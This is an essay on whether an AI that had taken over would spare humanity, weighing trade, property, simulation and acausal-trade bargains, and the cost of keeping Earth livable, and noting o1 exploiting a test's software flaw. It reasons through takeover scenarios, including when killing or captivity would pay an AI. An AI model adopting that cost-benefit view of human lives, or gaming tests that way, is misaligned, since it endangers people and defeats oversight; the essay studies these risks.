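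In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky works through Ricardo's arithmetic with two countries that trade hot dogs and buns. Both save labour, even though one is better at making everything. But the calculation assumes that everyone involved goes on existing. Yudkowsky uses horses as a counterexample, writing that in the real world it isn't always profitable to feed a horse enough hay to keep it alive.

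Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, bargain and own land, which could matter. The population figures also don't show how many horses their owners slaughtered and how many died without being replaced. Still, the horses are good evidence that a species can keep its comparative advantage and lose most of its population.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a forum post written in response to Yudkowsky, argues that the theory never applied to horses. In Ricardo's theory, each country can refuse to trade and support itself, so neither will accept a deal that leaves it worse off. Horses had no such choice. A dictator who conquered another country would still want its people to do whatever they were relatively best at, but would not have to pay them.

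In the worked example, a free human will refuse any wage below 1 unit of A an hour, because they could make that much alone. A ruler who can force people to work only has to keep them alive. If that takes half a unit an hour, the ruler keeps 3.5 of the 4 units and has no reason to offer a fair trade, unless captives work badly or take a lot of resources to guard. If keeping them alive uses land and energy worth 17 units an hour, forced labour isn't worthwhile either, and the ruler gains most by taking the land.

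Another post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, measures trade in energy. A human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human swaps a video for two hamburgers, both sides save energy. But the human spends 10,000 joules making the video, which saves the AI only 10. If the AI could take those 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos.

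### Ants and better trading partners

People who doubt that AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks they are wrong about why, because ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes or chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could live on about $3 of sugar a day and might work for $5. It could clear about 70 grams of crumbs a day, which she thinks is more than falls on the floor of a small cafeteria. The figures are rough (she takes the 70 grams from the time a colony needs to strip a small carcass), but light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour, so the ants could be worth hiring even if her estimates are well off.

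Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want, and ants may be unable to remember a deal and keep to it. AI and people can talk to each other, so the biggest obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply. She is right that the weak can still have something to offer. But ants would be useful because they can do things people can't, and she accepts that people will at some point have no such advantage over AI, though perhaps not until some time after AI becomes very powerful. Even without that advantage, people could offer to keep out of the AI's way, which is closer to settling a conflict than to selling labour.

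Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to Grace. He objects that a capable enough AI would turn people into better trading partners, however well the two sides communicate. He adds in a footnote that the replacement might be a drone that doesn't ask for payment. Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining someone who tries to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 of enjoyment from it, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

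In the worked example, machines could easily replace people. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year does at most as much work as a machine does in 8 hours. A machine that runs for 8,000 hours a year could therefore replace 1,000 people, and eight million machines could replace a workforce of eight billion.

Being able to replace people's labour doesn't give an AI a reason to kill them if it can build its machines from asteroids. Taken literally, Soares's objection also requires that the AI can make machines from human bodies more efficiently than from rock, or that it has already used up the rock. The AI would more plausibly want the land and energy people use, which it could take without such technology.

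Soares and Yudkowsky make a broader claim on the If Anyone Builds It site: for almost any goal, there is a better means than healthy, free people. This seems hard to dispute for an AI with mature technology, because matter can be arranged in a great many ways, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best arrangement for some unrelated goal were a human being.

In its first years of power, an AI could build only what it already knew how to build, and each improvement would have to repay its cost. If replacing a worker cost 100,000 A and saved 1,000 A a year, the investment would take a century to pay for itself. An AI that plans for millions of years might still make that investment, or it might wait a decade for a cheaper replacement. So the claim is much stronger as a prediction about the distant future than about the period just after a takeover. Even a long delay would only postpone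 the problem, though, unless the cost of replacement stopped falling.

The claim is also about people who are alive, healthy and free, so it is consistent with an AI keeping people captive because they are useful. To conclude that humans would go extinct, Soares and Yudkowsky need to show that people would be worth less to the AI than the alternatives in any condition, including the worst.

### Would AIs respect human property?

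People whose labour is worthless can still live on what they own. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse under full automation but most people to be much better off, because people also earn income from investments. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs. But they are right that ownership matters a great deal. In the worked example, a worker who owns no land starves because land is so expensive. Someone who owns twice as much land as they need can live on half of it and rent out the rest for about 17 A an hour, more than four times the highest possible wage.

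The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AIs might respect human property for their own reasons. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares people in a world of vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who obey the law. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings if the robots used the same law with people as among themselves, because even a small share of such a rich economy would buy a lot. In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

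The argument works even if people aren't useful, as long as AIs worry that stealing from people would make the AIs' own property less safe. Suppose people own a billionth of all wealth, and seizing it would slightly raise the chance of a war among the AIs that destroyed half of everything. If the extra chance were greater than 1 in 500 million, the AIs would expect to lose more than they gained. Because people would own so little, even a slight worry about setting a precedent could be enough to deter the AIs from taking it.

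But the AIs could avoid the precedent by agreeing that only AIs can own property. Human societies have often excluded groups in this way. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but the land was often worth more to them than the trade. Taking it did not stop them from enforcing contracts with one another.

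Retirees also have protections that people might lack among AIs. They can vote, and they have younger relatives who care about them. The workers who pay for their pensions also expect to draw pensions themselves one day, while no AI expects to become a human.

A reader commenting under *Prefer Law to Values* objected that a single central power would cheat, as rulers have for thousands of years, and that laws can only work if they prevent such a power from arising. This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument in the case of a takeover, because AIs that have seized power without human agreement have already overridden people's most important legal claims, evidently without losing the partners they needed. His reasoning applies better to a world where AIs grow rich lawfully while people gradually stop mattering to the economy.

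Even in that world, the law would protect people only as long as breaking it would harm the AIs' own interests. That could be a very long time if there were many AIs of similar strength and each needed the others' trust. If one AI ruled alone, nobody on Earth could punish it for breaking its promises to people.

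## Could humans be worth keeping for information, as insurance or for other powers?

An AI with no rivals on Earth and no need for human workers might still keep people to study them, to have them in reserve, or in case someone more powerful is watching.

Most of these suggestions come from open letters to future AIs. Turchin expects an AI to read what people have written about AI, so he collected about 40 arguments for sparing humanity and published them where it could find them. In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller posted a shorter appeal on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Chakrabarti (2025) revised it to focus less on human interests, while admitting that this was probably quixotic.

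Turchin includes weak arguments on purpose, hoping that at least one will work. If 40 arguments were independent and each had a 1% chance of being right, there would be a 33% chance that at least one was. But many of his arguments assume that someone is watching the AI and will reward it for kindness. If all 40 did, the chance could be as low as 1%, so the number of arguments is weak evidence that any of them is right.

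### People as evidence

An AI that spreads through space may meet other civilisations, or the AIs that replaced them. Knowing how evolved species behave and what kinds of AI they tend to build would help it, and humanity is the only example it has. Turchin thinks an AI would simulate human history many times to estimate how likely its own creation was. It could also use the simulations to work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. If it killed everyone early on, it would have less information to build the simulations from. Chakrabarti makes a similar point about societies. Humans are a real example of an evolved species that acts in groups, and data on them could be useful if the AI meets another such species.

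An AI could learn things from living people that it couldn't learn from archives, such as how a human society reacts to meeting aliens, which has never happened. But if the AI could simulate people accurately, it could run that experiment without them. Otherwise, it would want human subjects, and it might prefer to keep them captive.

An AI studying humans to learn about alien civilisations also wouldn't need many of them. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate the share of humanity with a given trait to within about one percentage point. Studying all eight billion would remove the remaining error, but few questions about alien civilisations are likely to depend on a difference that small.

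Chakrabarti does give a reason to keep a large population. A few people in many billions produce ideas unlike anything before them, and the rest sustain the culture that makes those people possible. He suggests that an AI keep such a population in case the human way of handling information complements its own. This argument is stronger if the AI's copies all think alike than if it can design new kinds of mind, because then it could build unusual thinkers to look for unusual ideas instead of waiting for one to be born.

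Turchin also argues that an AI without subjective experience might never work out what experience is or whether it matters, and couldn't be sure that a scanned brain still had any. In that case, it would need biological people. He adds some stranger possibilities, such as human consciousness playing a part in quantum physics, but gives these at most a 1 in 1,000 chance. The consciousness argument is unusual because records can't replace the people, though a village of them might be enough.

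He also tells the AI that its creators know what its goals were supposed to be, and that if it kills them it will never find out. That is a good reason to spare them if the AI is trying to do what they meant, but a misaligned AI may already know that they meant something else and not care.

### The value of waiting

People might turn out to be useful in some way that nobody has thought of. An AI can't simply undo an extinction, so Turchin advises it to put off every irreversible act at least until it has finished improving itself and exploring the universe. This argument appeals to option value, the term *O* in the sum *V(t)*.

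Let *p* be the chance that the AI will one day need people, *B* the benefit of having them if it does, and *C* the total cost of their upkeep in the meantime. Leaving aside the danger people pose and the space they take up, keeping them pays if

*p × B > C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 1 in 1,000, *B* is 1,000,000 units and *C* is 200 units. The expected benefit is 1,000 units, five times *C*. The AI should keep everyone, even though it is 99.9% sure it will never need them.

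That calculation compares keeping everyone with keeping nothing. The AI could instead store genomes, written records and brain scans, with or without keeping a small group of people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the records would provide 95% of the benefit for 1 unit, and adding 1,000 living people would raise this to 99% for another 2 units.

| What the AI keeps | Share of the benefit | Expected benefit | Cost | Net value |
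|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Records and scans | 95% | 950 | 1 | 949 |
| Records, scans and 1,000 people | 99% | 990 | 3 | 987 |
| Everyone | 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

Keeping everyone is still much better than keeping nothing, but it is now worse than keeping the records alone or the records with 1,000 people. Going from 1,000 people to all eight billion gains the AI 10 units and loses it 197. If *p* were 1 in 100,000, the AI would do best to keep only the records and no living people, which would be worth 8.5 units. Keeping the records with 1,000 people would be worth 6.9 units, and keeping everyone would lose 190.

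In general, if records would provide a share *f* of the benefit at a cost of *c*, keeping everyone beats keeping only the records when

*p × B × (1 − f) > C − c*

In the first example, the records would have to provide less than about 80% of the benefit. Nobody knows the true share, because it depends on what the AI would need people for, and the argument is about needs that nobody can foresee.

Chakrabarti suggests that preserving people and their ecosystem might take fewer resources than destroying them and bringing them back. But the AI would have to spend resources on upkeep whether or not it ever needed people, and on re-creation only if it did. In the example, keeping records instead of people saves the AI 199 units, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will have to re-create humanity. Even if records allowed a perfect re-creation, keeping people would take fewer resources on average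 only if re-creating them took more than 199,000 units, about a thousand times as much as upkeep. Chakrabarti also suggests that people who knew the AI had killed them once would be less willing to trust it. This loss of trust is harder to quantify, but it would matter much more if the AI needed their cooperation than if it only wanted to study them.

How much an AI could recover later also depends on the kind of record it keeps. It might grow new humans from stored genomes, but they would know no language and remember nothing. Books and videos would supply some of the culture. A good enough brain scan might preserve the person, but nobody can make one today, and an AI that had just taken over might not be able to either. Killing everyone before such scans were possible would destroy information that no later technology could recover. So the option-value argument is strongest soon after a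 takeover, and an AI that accepted it would at least wait until it could scan people well before killing them.

After that, the argument gives an AI much less reason to keep people alive. Turchin suggests that an AI in a hurry for materials could upload human minds first and re-create the Earth later, when resources are easier to get. He means this as a plea, but it also shows how an AI could keep its options open with nobody left alive. The chance of an unforeseen use for humans should also shrink as the AI learns more, and Turchin's advice to wait no longer applies once the AI has finished exploring.

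### A backup for the machines

People might also survive something that destroys the machines. A strong solar storm could wreck power grids and leave most people unharmed, while a plague could kill people and leave the machines intact. An AI might therefore keep humans as a hedge, because they face different risks. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, written by someone who used to support Google's data-centre hardware, argues that computers break all the time and that no AI can predict a chaotic world far enough ahead to guarantee its own survival. It adds that humans are intelligent, repair and copy themselves, and have bodies made of common materials.

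Several readers thought an AI could protect itself in other ways. One pointed out it could keep extra copies of its data and leave spare drives switched off for years. The parts that usually fail first, such as fans and spinning disks, are mostly easier to make than chips. Another suggested it could engineer a creature much better at maintenance than a human. A third thought it would probably keep people alive, but in a prison or a zoo.

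To work as a backup, people would also have to survive the disaster, know how to rebuild the AI, and want to. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something destroys all the machines, a 50% chance that people survive it, and a 10% chance that they then restore the AI. The chance that humans end up restoring the AI after such a disaster is then 1 in 2,000. These numbers are invented, but 10% may be generous, since people the AI had conquered would have strong reason to leave it switched off. A dormant copy of the AI in a shielded vault on the Moon, with a few robots, would at least share the AI's goals.

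Humans would be most useful as insurance against a fault that all the machines shared, including the spares, such as a mistake in the AI's own design. Even then, a small group wouldn't be enough, because a thousand people in a habitat couldn't restart the chip industry. So the insurance argument, if it works at all, favours keeping a large and technically skilled population, which would also be the most able to build a rival AI.

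### Aliens and later AIs

The remaining arguments are that others might reward an AI for preserving humans. Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored human minds to aliens, and Turchin suggests that it could sell them to another, benevolent AI. The prospect of a sale gives an AI a reason to keep brain scans, but not necessarily living people, unless the buyers insist on living people.

Chakrabarti argues that aliens might judge an AI by how it had treated its makers, and might see one that had spared humanity as a safer partner. They might have picked up our radio signals or already be watching the Earth, and they might be able to tell survivors from re-created humans. If life on different planets had a common origin, the aliens might also be distant relatives of ours and resent whoever killed us.

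This depends heavily on where the aliens are. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) estimates that the nearest aliens expanding through space are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would have taken the Earth by now. Our radio signals have travelled only a little over 100 light years, so aliens that far away know nothing about us, and the AI would have a very long time to prepare its story before it met them. Aliens already here and hiding would be better witnesses, but there is no good evidence that any exist.

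Chakrabarti also thinks an AI might spare humans to set an example for the AIs it creates. Because nothing travels faster than light, it can't closely control copies of itself around distant stars, and their goals may drift. The original AI would be safer if AIs had a custom of not killing their creators. But the custom could easily cover only creators who are AIs, just as AIs could agree that only AIs can own property. Checking its successors' designs carefully would also protect the AI better than being kind to an unrelated species.

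### The simulation argument

If the world is a computer simulation, a reward could also come from whoever runs it. Rolf Nelson posted a plan based on this idea to SL4, an online message board, in 2007. As Turchin describes it, Nelson promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate the hostile AIs they might have built instead. It would switch off any simulated AI that destroyed its simulated humans. A real hostile AI that knew about the promise couldn't be sure that it wasn't simulated, so it would have a reason to spare humans.

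In case he had made the wrong promise, Nelson planned to ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best in 2007, and then act as though he had made that one.

Turchin also summarises a related proposal from Bostrom's "Hail Mary" paper, which is to give an AI a goal that makes it want to follow the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse. This is a last resort for designers who have a little control over an AI's goals, and it requires them to succeed in giving the AI that particular goal. Nelson's promise has no such requirement and is addressed to an AI that nobody controls.

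Donald Hobson raised a problem for Nelson's version in a comment on an early draft of Turchin's letter. An AI that cares only about real paperclips can't make any in a simulation, so it loses nothing if it is switched off there. It should therefore act as though it were in the real world. Turchin replies that people may test an AI in a simulation before releasing it, in which case it would lose its chance to act in the real world if it behaved badly. He adds that an AI in the real world might also have observers, such as aliens.

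Matolcsi avoids Hobson's problem by offering the AI a reward in the real world. He imagines that humanity (or a species like it) builds a safe superintelligence, settles a large part of the universe, and uses a little of its wealth to run many simulations of civilisations about to build AI. When a simulated AI takes over, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it has to prevent other dangerous AIs, leave people otherwise unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that passes gets 10 real planets to use as it likes, within limits, while the best that one that fails can expect is a server to run on.

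An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can work out whether this is a good deal. Let *q* be its probability of being in such a simulation. If it spares the Earth, it gains 10 planets with probability *q* and gives up one planet with probability 1 − *q*. Sparing the Earth pays if

*10q > 1 − q*

which means that *q* must be more than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Turchin estimates a 50% chance that the AI is in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation is testing its behaviour, and a 10% chance that such a test is mainly about violence towards its creators, which gives 0.5% overall. He calls these minimum figures but doesn't derive them. At 0.5%, a reward of ten planets would be far too small, and the AI would have to be offered more than 199. Matolcsi's proposal allows for this, because he says that 10 is a made-up number and that the simulators could raise the reward, or run more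 simulations, until the deal was clearly worthwhile.

His offer would also reward an AI for keeping just a few people. He would subtract from the 10 planets for each person the AI killed, but would still give 2 for leaving some permanent population in freedom. He would also give 2 for brain scans running in a virtual world, if the copies had experiences like ours. Suppose the AI gives up almost nothing to keep a small population, but a planet to leave everyone on Earth. If *q* is the probability it assigns to being in a simulation, keeping the small group is worth 2*q* planets and sparing everyone is worth 10*q* − (1 − *q*). Sparing everyone is better only if *q* is above 1 in 9, or about 11%. Below that, the AI would keep only the small group.

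The deal would also do little to prevent killing during the takeover. Matolcsi expects that an AI wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would attack the United States if that made it more likely to win. Losing part of a 10-planet reward would matter far less to the AI than losing the chance to conquer the universe.

Matolcsi thinks people could get better terms from an AI with modest goals, such as one that only wants to survive, because such an AI gains little from an extra planet and loses everything if the simulators switch it off. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared people, and give it at most 25% if it harmed them needlessly. He admits that such an AI might do better by conquering the universe, simulating its own early life many times, and rewarding every copy.

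### Trading with someone you can't talk to

Matolcsi regards his proposal as essentially a form of acausal trade, like the deals in Turchin's equation. The people who succeed in building safe AI reward the simulated AIs with planets, and people in other worlds survive because hostile AIs there expect the reward. No message passes between these worlds. The successful civilisation could have filled those planets with happy people, so Matolcsi says that someone who wants to maximise total happiness should refuse the trade. He would make it anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

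Christiano made a similar argument in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that even odd arguments for cooperation could be enough to persuade it. Humans would gladly give up more than a billionth of a universe to survive, he argued, and one way to do so would be to simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, then reward the kind ones. He knew that Soares and Yudkowsky thought this was wrong, but said they had never given a plausible argument against it. Soares replied that one version, which relies on distant agents making similar decisions, had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely.

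One of Soares's more specific objections, which Matolcsi quotes, is that there is no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi replies that an AI would consider who might want to simulate the Earth just before an AI takeover, and that the descendants of a species like ours are obvious candidates. He concedes that there might be so many other candidates, all wanting different things, that the AI would ignore them all.

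Soares also doubts that the survivors would have enough to offer. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Even if we judge humanity's chance of success to be 20%, humanity may not succeed in 20% of the branches, because the outcome may already be nearly settled without our knowing which way. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips in a row, it happens in about 1 branch in 4 × 10²², and the survivors could hardly buy a single star for everyone else even by spending all they had.

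This would be decisive if the chance were that small. But if humanity succeeded in one branch in a million, the survivors would need to give up a little over a million planets for each one the AI spared, and our galaxy alone has more than 100 billion stars. Matolcsi adds that the branches needn't start from today. Any civilisation similar enough to make the same promise would count, including ones that split from ours 200 years ago and handled AI better. That seems a good answer, provided the AI sees such civilisations as evidence about its own situation.

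Soares also objects that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer an AI. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and people who never met either would have to guess. This is a problem for trade between separate worlds, but simulators can examine the AI they are testing and give it whatever it wants.

Soares also suspects that the survivors would rather spend their resources on themselves. Matolcsi answers that he and many others would pay, and that a small minority could cover the cost. He complains that Soares and Yudkowsky tell people their children will probably die, even though, if the obstacle is unwillingness to pay, promising a billionth of humanity's future wealth could make those deaths much less likely.

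They also disagree about threats. Soares thinks a clever AI would refuse to give in to threats, because giving in invites more of them. This objection applies to Turchin's letter, which asks future friendly AIs to punish simulated AIs that misbehave. Matolcsi instead offers a reward and, in most cases, a safe retirement for AIs that fail.

Matolcsi makes the stronger case in most of these exchanges, but he mainly shows that the deal could be worth taking. An AI might still dismiss it, as many shrewd people would if asked to give up something real for a reward from unseen simulators. He acknowledges this risk.

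### Rewards for killing

If a tiny chance of a huge reward is enough to make an AI spare people, a tiny chance of a huge reward for killing them should count too. Critics have long made the same kind of objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it sensible to believe in God, by pointing out that another god might reward disbelief.

Suppose there is a probability *a* that someone will pay the AI *X* for sparing humans, and a probability *b* that someone will pay it *X* for killing them. The outside reward in *V(t)* is then

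*R = (a − b) × X*

If *X* is a trillion units, a difference of one in a billion between *a* and *b* is worth 1,000 units, which is more than anyone's upkeep in the earlier example. But the difference favours killing if *b* is larger, and nobody can estimate either number that precisely.

Matolcsi does give a reason to think *a* is larger. He has publicly promised to pay AIs that spare people, and says his main reason for writing was to give future AIs this evidence. Hardly anyone promises to reward an AI for killing everyone. Still, a promise on a forum is easy to make, and some of the other evidence is worse. Turchin ends his letter by claiming that at least one of several statements is true, including that he is a messenger from the simulation's owners and that he knows how to work miracles. He says he wants to stop others from manipulating AIs with such claims, but an AI that reads this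 ending might reasonably trust the rest of the letter less.

Turchin's main answer to the objection is that an AI can spare humanity now and still kill people later if it finds a reason to, but once it has killed them it can't carry out any plan that needs them. So when the arguments on each side are equally weak, the AI should wait.

This argument works well against an AI that is about to destroy the only copy of something. It works less well once the AI has good brain scans, which make killing people partly reversible and preserve most of the AI's options. Waiting can also be irreversible, because the people it spared might build a rival AI that defeats it. And a reward for killing might have a deadline, such as a prize for the AI that expands fastest.

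Even if nobody rewards an AI for speed, it loses galaxies by delaying, because the expansion of the universe carries some permanently out of reach every year. An AI that slows down its industry to keep the Earth livable will never get those galaxies back. Matolcsi accepts that an AI that spares humanity may lose more from this delay than from giving up one planet.

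## What would it cost an AI to spare humans?

People need sunlight, breathable air and mild temperatures. An AI that had taken over might multiply its machines and energy use very quickly and then start settling space. This expansion could make Earth unlivable even if the AI didn't want to kill anyone. To spare humans, the AI would have to expand more carefully, and the delay would leave fewer galaxies within its reach.

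### How industrial expansion would kill people

Heat would probably be the first danger, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity controls about 12 trillion watts of power, and the Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight (Toby Ord, *The Edges of Our Universe*, 2021). A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to shed, so if industry's waste heat grew to 1% of that sunlight, the planet would warm by about 0.7°C. If the waste heat equalled the sunlight, the average temperature would rise by more than 50°C. Industry would reach the first point after a little over 7 doublings of today's power use and the second after 14.

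Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay about economic growth after AI automates human work, suggests that machines and other physical capital would initially double in about a year, and that this could fall to a few weeks as technology approaches its limits. The Earth would go from slightly warmer to uninhabitable in about seven doublings, which would take seven years at one doubling a year or seven months at one a month. Christiano thinks that climate damage from rapid industrialization is a more plausible and more important cause of death than the frozen Earth Soares describes.

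Earth would probably lose its sunlight later. *Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg, describes machines that take Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun. Under the paper's assumptions, this takes 31 years, with most of the material moved in the last four because the collectors power the construction of more collectors. People on Earth would notice little until the last few years, when they would lose nearly all their daylight. The land would freeze within months, but the oceans would take centuries to freeze.

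An AI could also burn the biosphere for fuel. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI that already collected all the sunlight reaching Earth would therefore gain about ten days' worth of energy by burning the whole biosphere. An AI that collected all the Sun's light would gain less than a thousandth of a second's worth.

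All this assumes that the AI wants to expand. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, acknowledges that some AIs might not want to, perhaps because they dislike change. But if several AIs shared power and only one wanted to expand, it would do so unless the others stopped it or reached an agreement with it.

Yudkowsky expects AIs to be ambitious because companies train them on hard problems. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's software, started the program and read out the answer. This is good evidence that a model will persist at a task it is given, but weak evidence that an AI would try to take all of a star's energy.

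### Light and matter

Sparing people would use up very little light. Yudkowsky puts the Earth's share of the Sun's output at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth. He got the number from a chatbot, but it is easy to check. The Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*², and at the Earth's distance *d* the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². With *r* at 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and *d* at 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, the share is

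*r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

A gap that let only this light through would have to follow the Earth, but collectors near the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does. The AI could instead leave a gap along the Earth's whole orbit. This ring would take up *r*/*d* of the shell, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly 100,000 times as much as the smaller gap.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point. The Sun is more than 100 times as wide as the Earth, so a shell at Mercury's distance would need a ring-shaped gap covering about 0.7% of its area to avoid ever blocking part of the Sun's disc from the Earth's view. But almost all the light passing through the gap would miss the Earth, and the AI could catch it with collectors farther out. The gap would make the shell harder to design, but the energy lost for good could still be close to Yudkowsky's figure.

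People living away from Earth would need even less light. Yudkowsky notes that at 100 watts per body, everyone alive needs 800 billion watts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food under lamps might take hundreds of times as much, still less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* says that even several superintelligent guards for each person would not use much energy compared with the person's own body.

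Turchin estimates that housing everyone in space would take 10 tonnes of matter per person, or roughly 100 billion tonnes in all. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much and makes up about half of the easily reached solid material in the inner Solar System, so the habitat would take less than one part in 100 billion of that material. Ten tonnes is probably too low, since the International Space Station, his point of comparison, weighs 50 tonnes for each of its six crew and still depends on supplies from Earth. But even 1,000 tonnes per person would take less than one part in a billion of the material.

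The Solar System is a small part of what an AI could gain by settling space. Ord estimates that the affectable universe, the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach, contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars. After launching its ships, an AI could leave the Solar System to humans forever and give up at most one in 10²¹ of those stars. Nearly all of the upkeep cost, *C* in the sum *V(t)*, would therefore come from delay.

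### The price of delay

The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that the affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or roughly 1 part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies. The share is nearly the same for ships travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

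| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 days | 10⁻¹² (a trillionth) |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 years | 10⁻⁹ (a billionth) |
| 5,000 years | 10⁻⁶ (a millionth) |

Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its long-run resources. Ord's rate supports this, since the AI would lose only a fifth of a billionth from even a full year's delay. Christiano guesses that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth by killing everyone, which corresponds to a delay of between five years and two days. His own estimate of the delay, closer to a month than a year, is well within that range.

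Ord's rate can be used to calculate the loss from a given delay, but not the length of the delay. Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano derives the one-month figure, and Christiano says that working it out is complicated. As an invented example, suppose protecting the Earth meant starting the space industry at a hundredth of the size it would otherwise have had. The AI would need between six and seven doublings to catch up. That takes about a month if industry doubles every five days. At Forethought's initial rate of one doubling a year, it takes more than six years, and the loss is slightly over a billionth.

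So a month may be too short, but this makes little difference for a patient AI, which would have to wait 5,000 years to lose even a millionth of the galaxies.

Ord leaves out the starlight wasted during the delay. The Sun has about 5 billion years of fuel left, so for a star like the Sun, each year's delay wastes roughly another 1 part in 5 billion, which would about double the loss. His rate also assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating. He warns that this isn't settled, and if it's wrong, an AI might lose much less by waiting.

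### Earth, shelters or stored minds

Keeping the Earth livable would take more resources than any other way of sparing people, though Greenblatt still expects it to take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. The AI would have to limit its waste heat, leave the biosphere alone, let sunlight reach the Earth and not use the planet as building material. Turchin thinks the Earth would not survive if an AI were in a hurry to build a large shell around the Sun. But he notes that the Earth's gravity makes it a poor place to mine compared with asteroids, and Armstrong and Sandberg's design needs material only from Mercury.

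The AI would give up less by keeping people in shelters, because it could let the oceans boil as long as the shelters held. Greenblatt doesn't give a separate figure for this. The shelters would use almost none of the light and matter available to the AI, so what it gave up would depend mainly on how long it took to build them and move people in. Building shelters for eight billion people before the climate failed could be a large project for an AI that had only just taken over, though sheltering a few thousand would not be.

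Keeping people as stored minds would take the fewest resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping them only as uploads (minds running on computers) would take around a trillionth or less of the AI's resources, equivalent to a two-day delay. Storing the data without running it would take even less. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computer memory could hold exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Even at an exabyte per person, the memory needed for scans of everyone alive would weigh only tens of tonnes. But the AI would first have to learn how to scan a brain well enough, and that could take far longer than two days.

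An AI with a very weak reason to preserve people might therefore devote resources to the scans or the shelters but not to preserving the Earth. The argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so takes few resources is strongest for these options, which most people would like least.

### Does a low price make survival likely?

Yudkowsky accepts that sparing the Earth would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, but denies that this protects anyone. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune, yet Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich. Even if he handed out $77 at a time at random until he had nothing left, he could pay for only about two billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. An AI with no interest in people would likewise have no reason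 to leave the Earth its sunlight.

Christiano reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. He expects even a faint preference for or against keeping people to decide whether an AI spares them, because a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on the environment, on strangers they mostly don't care about, and on gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

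These two arguments are compatible. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could certainly spend $77 on a cookie, but that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Christiano would agree, and he thinks an AI would probably have some slight desire to spare humans. They disagree about how often an AI would end up caring about people at all, and in what way.

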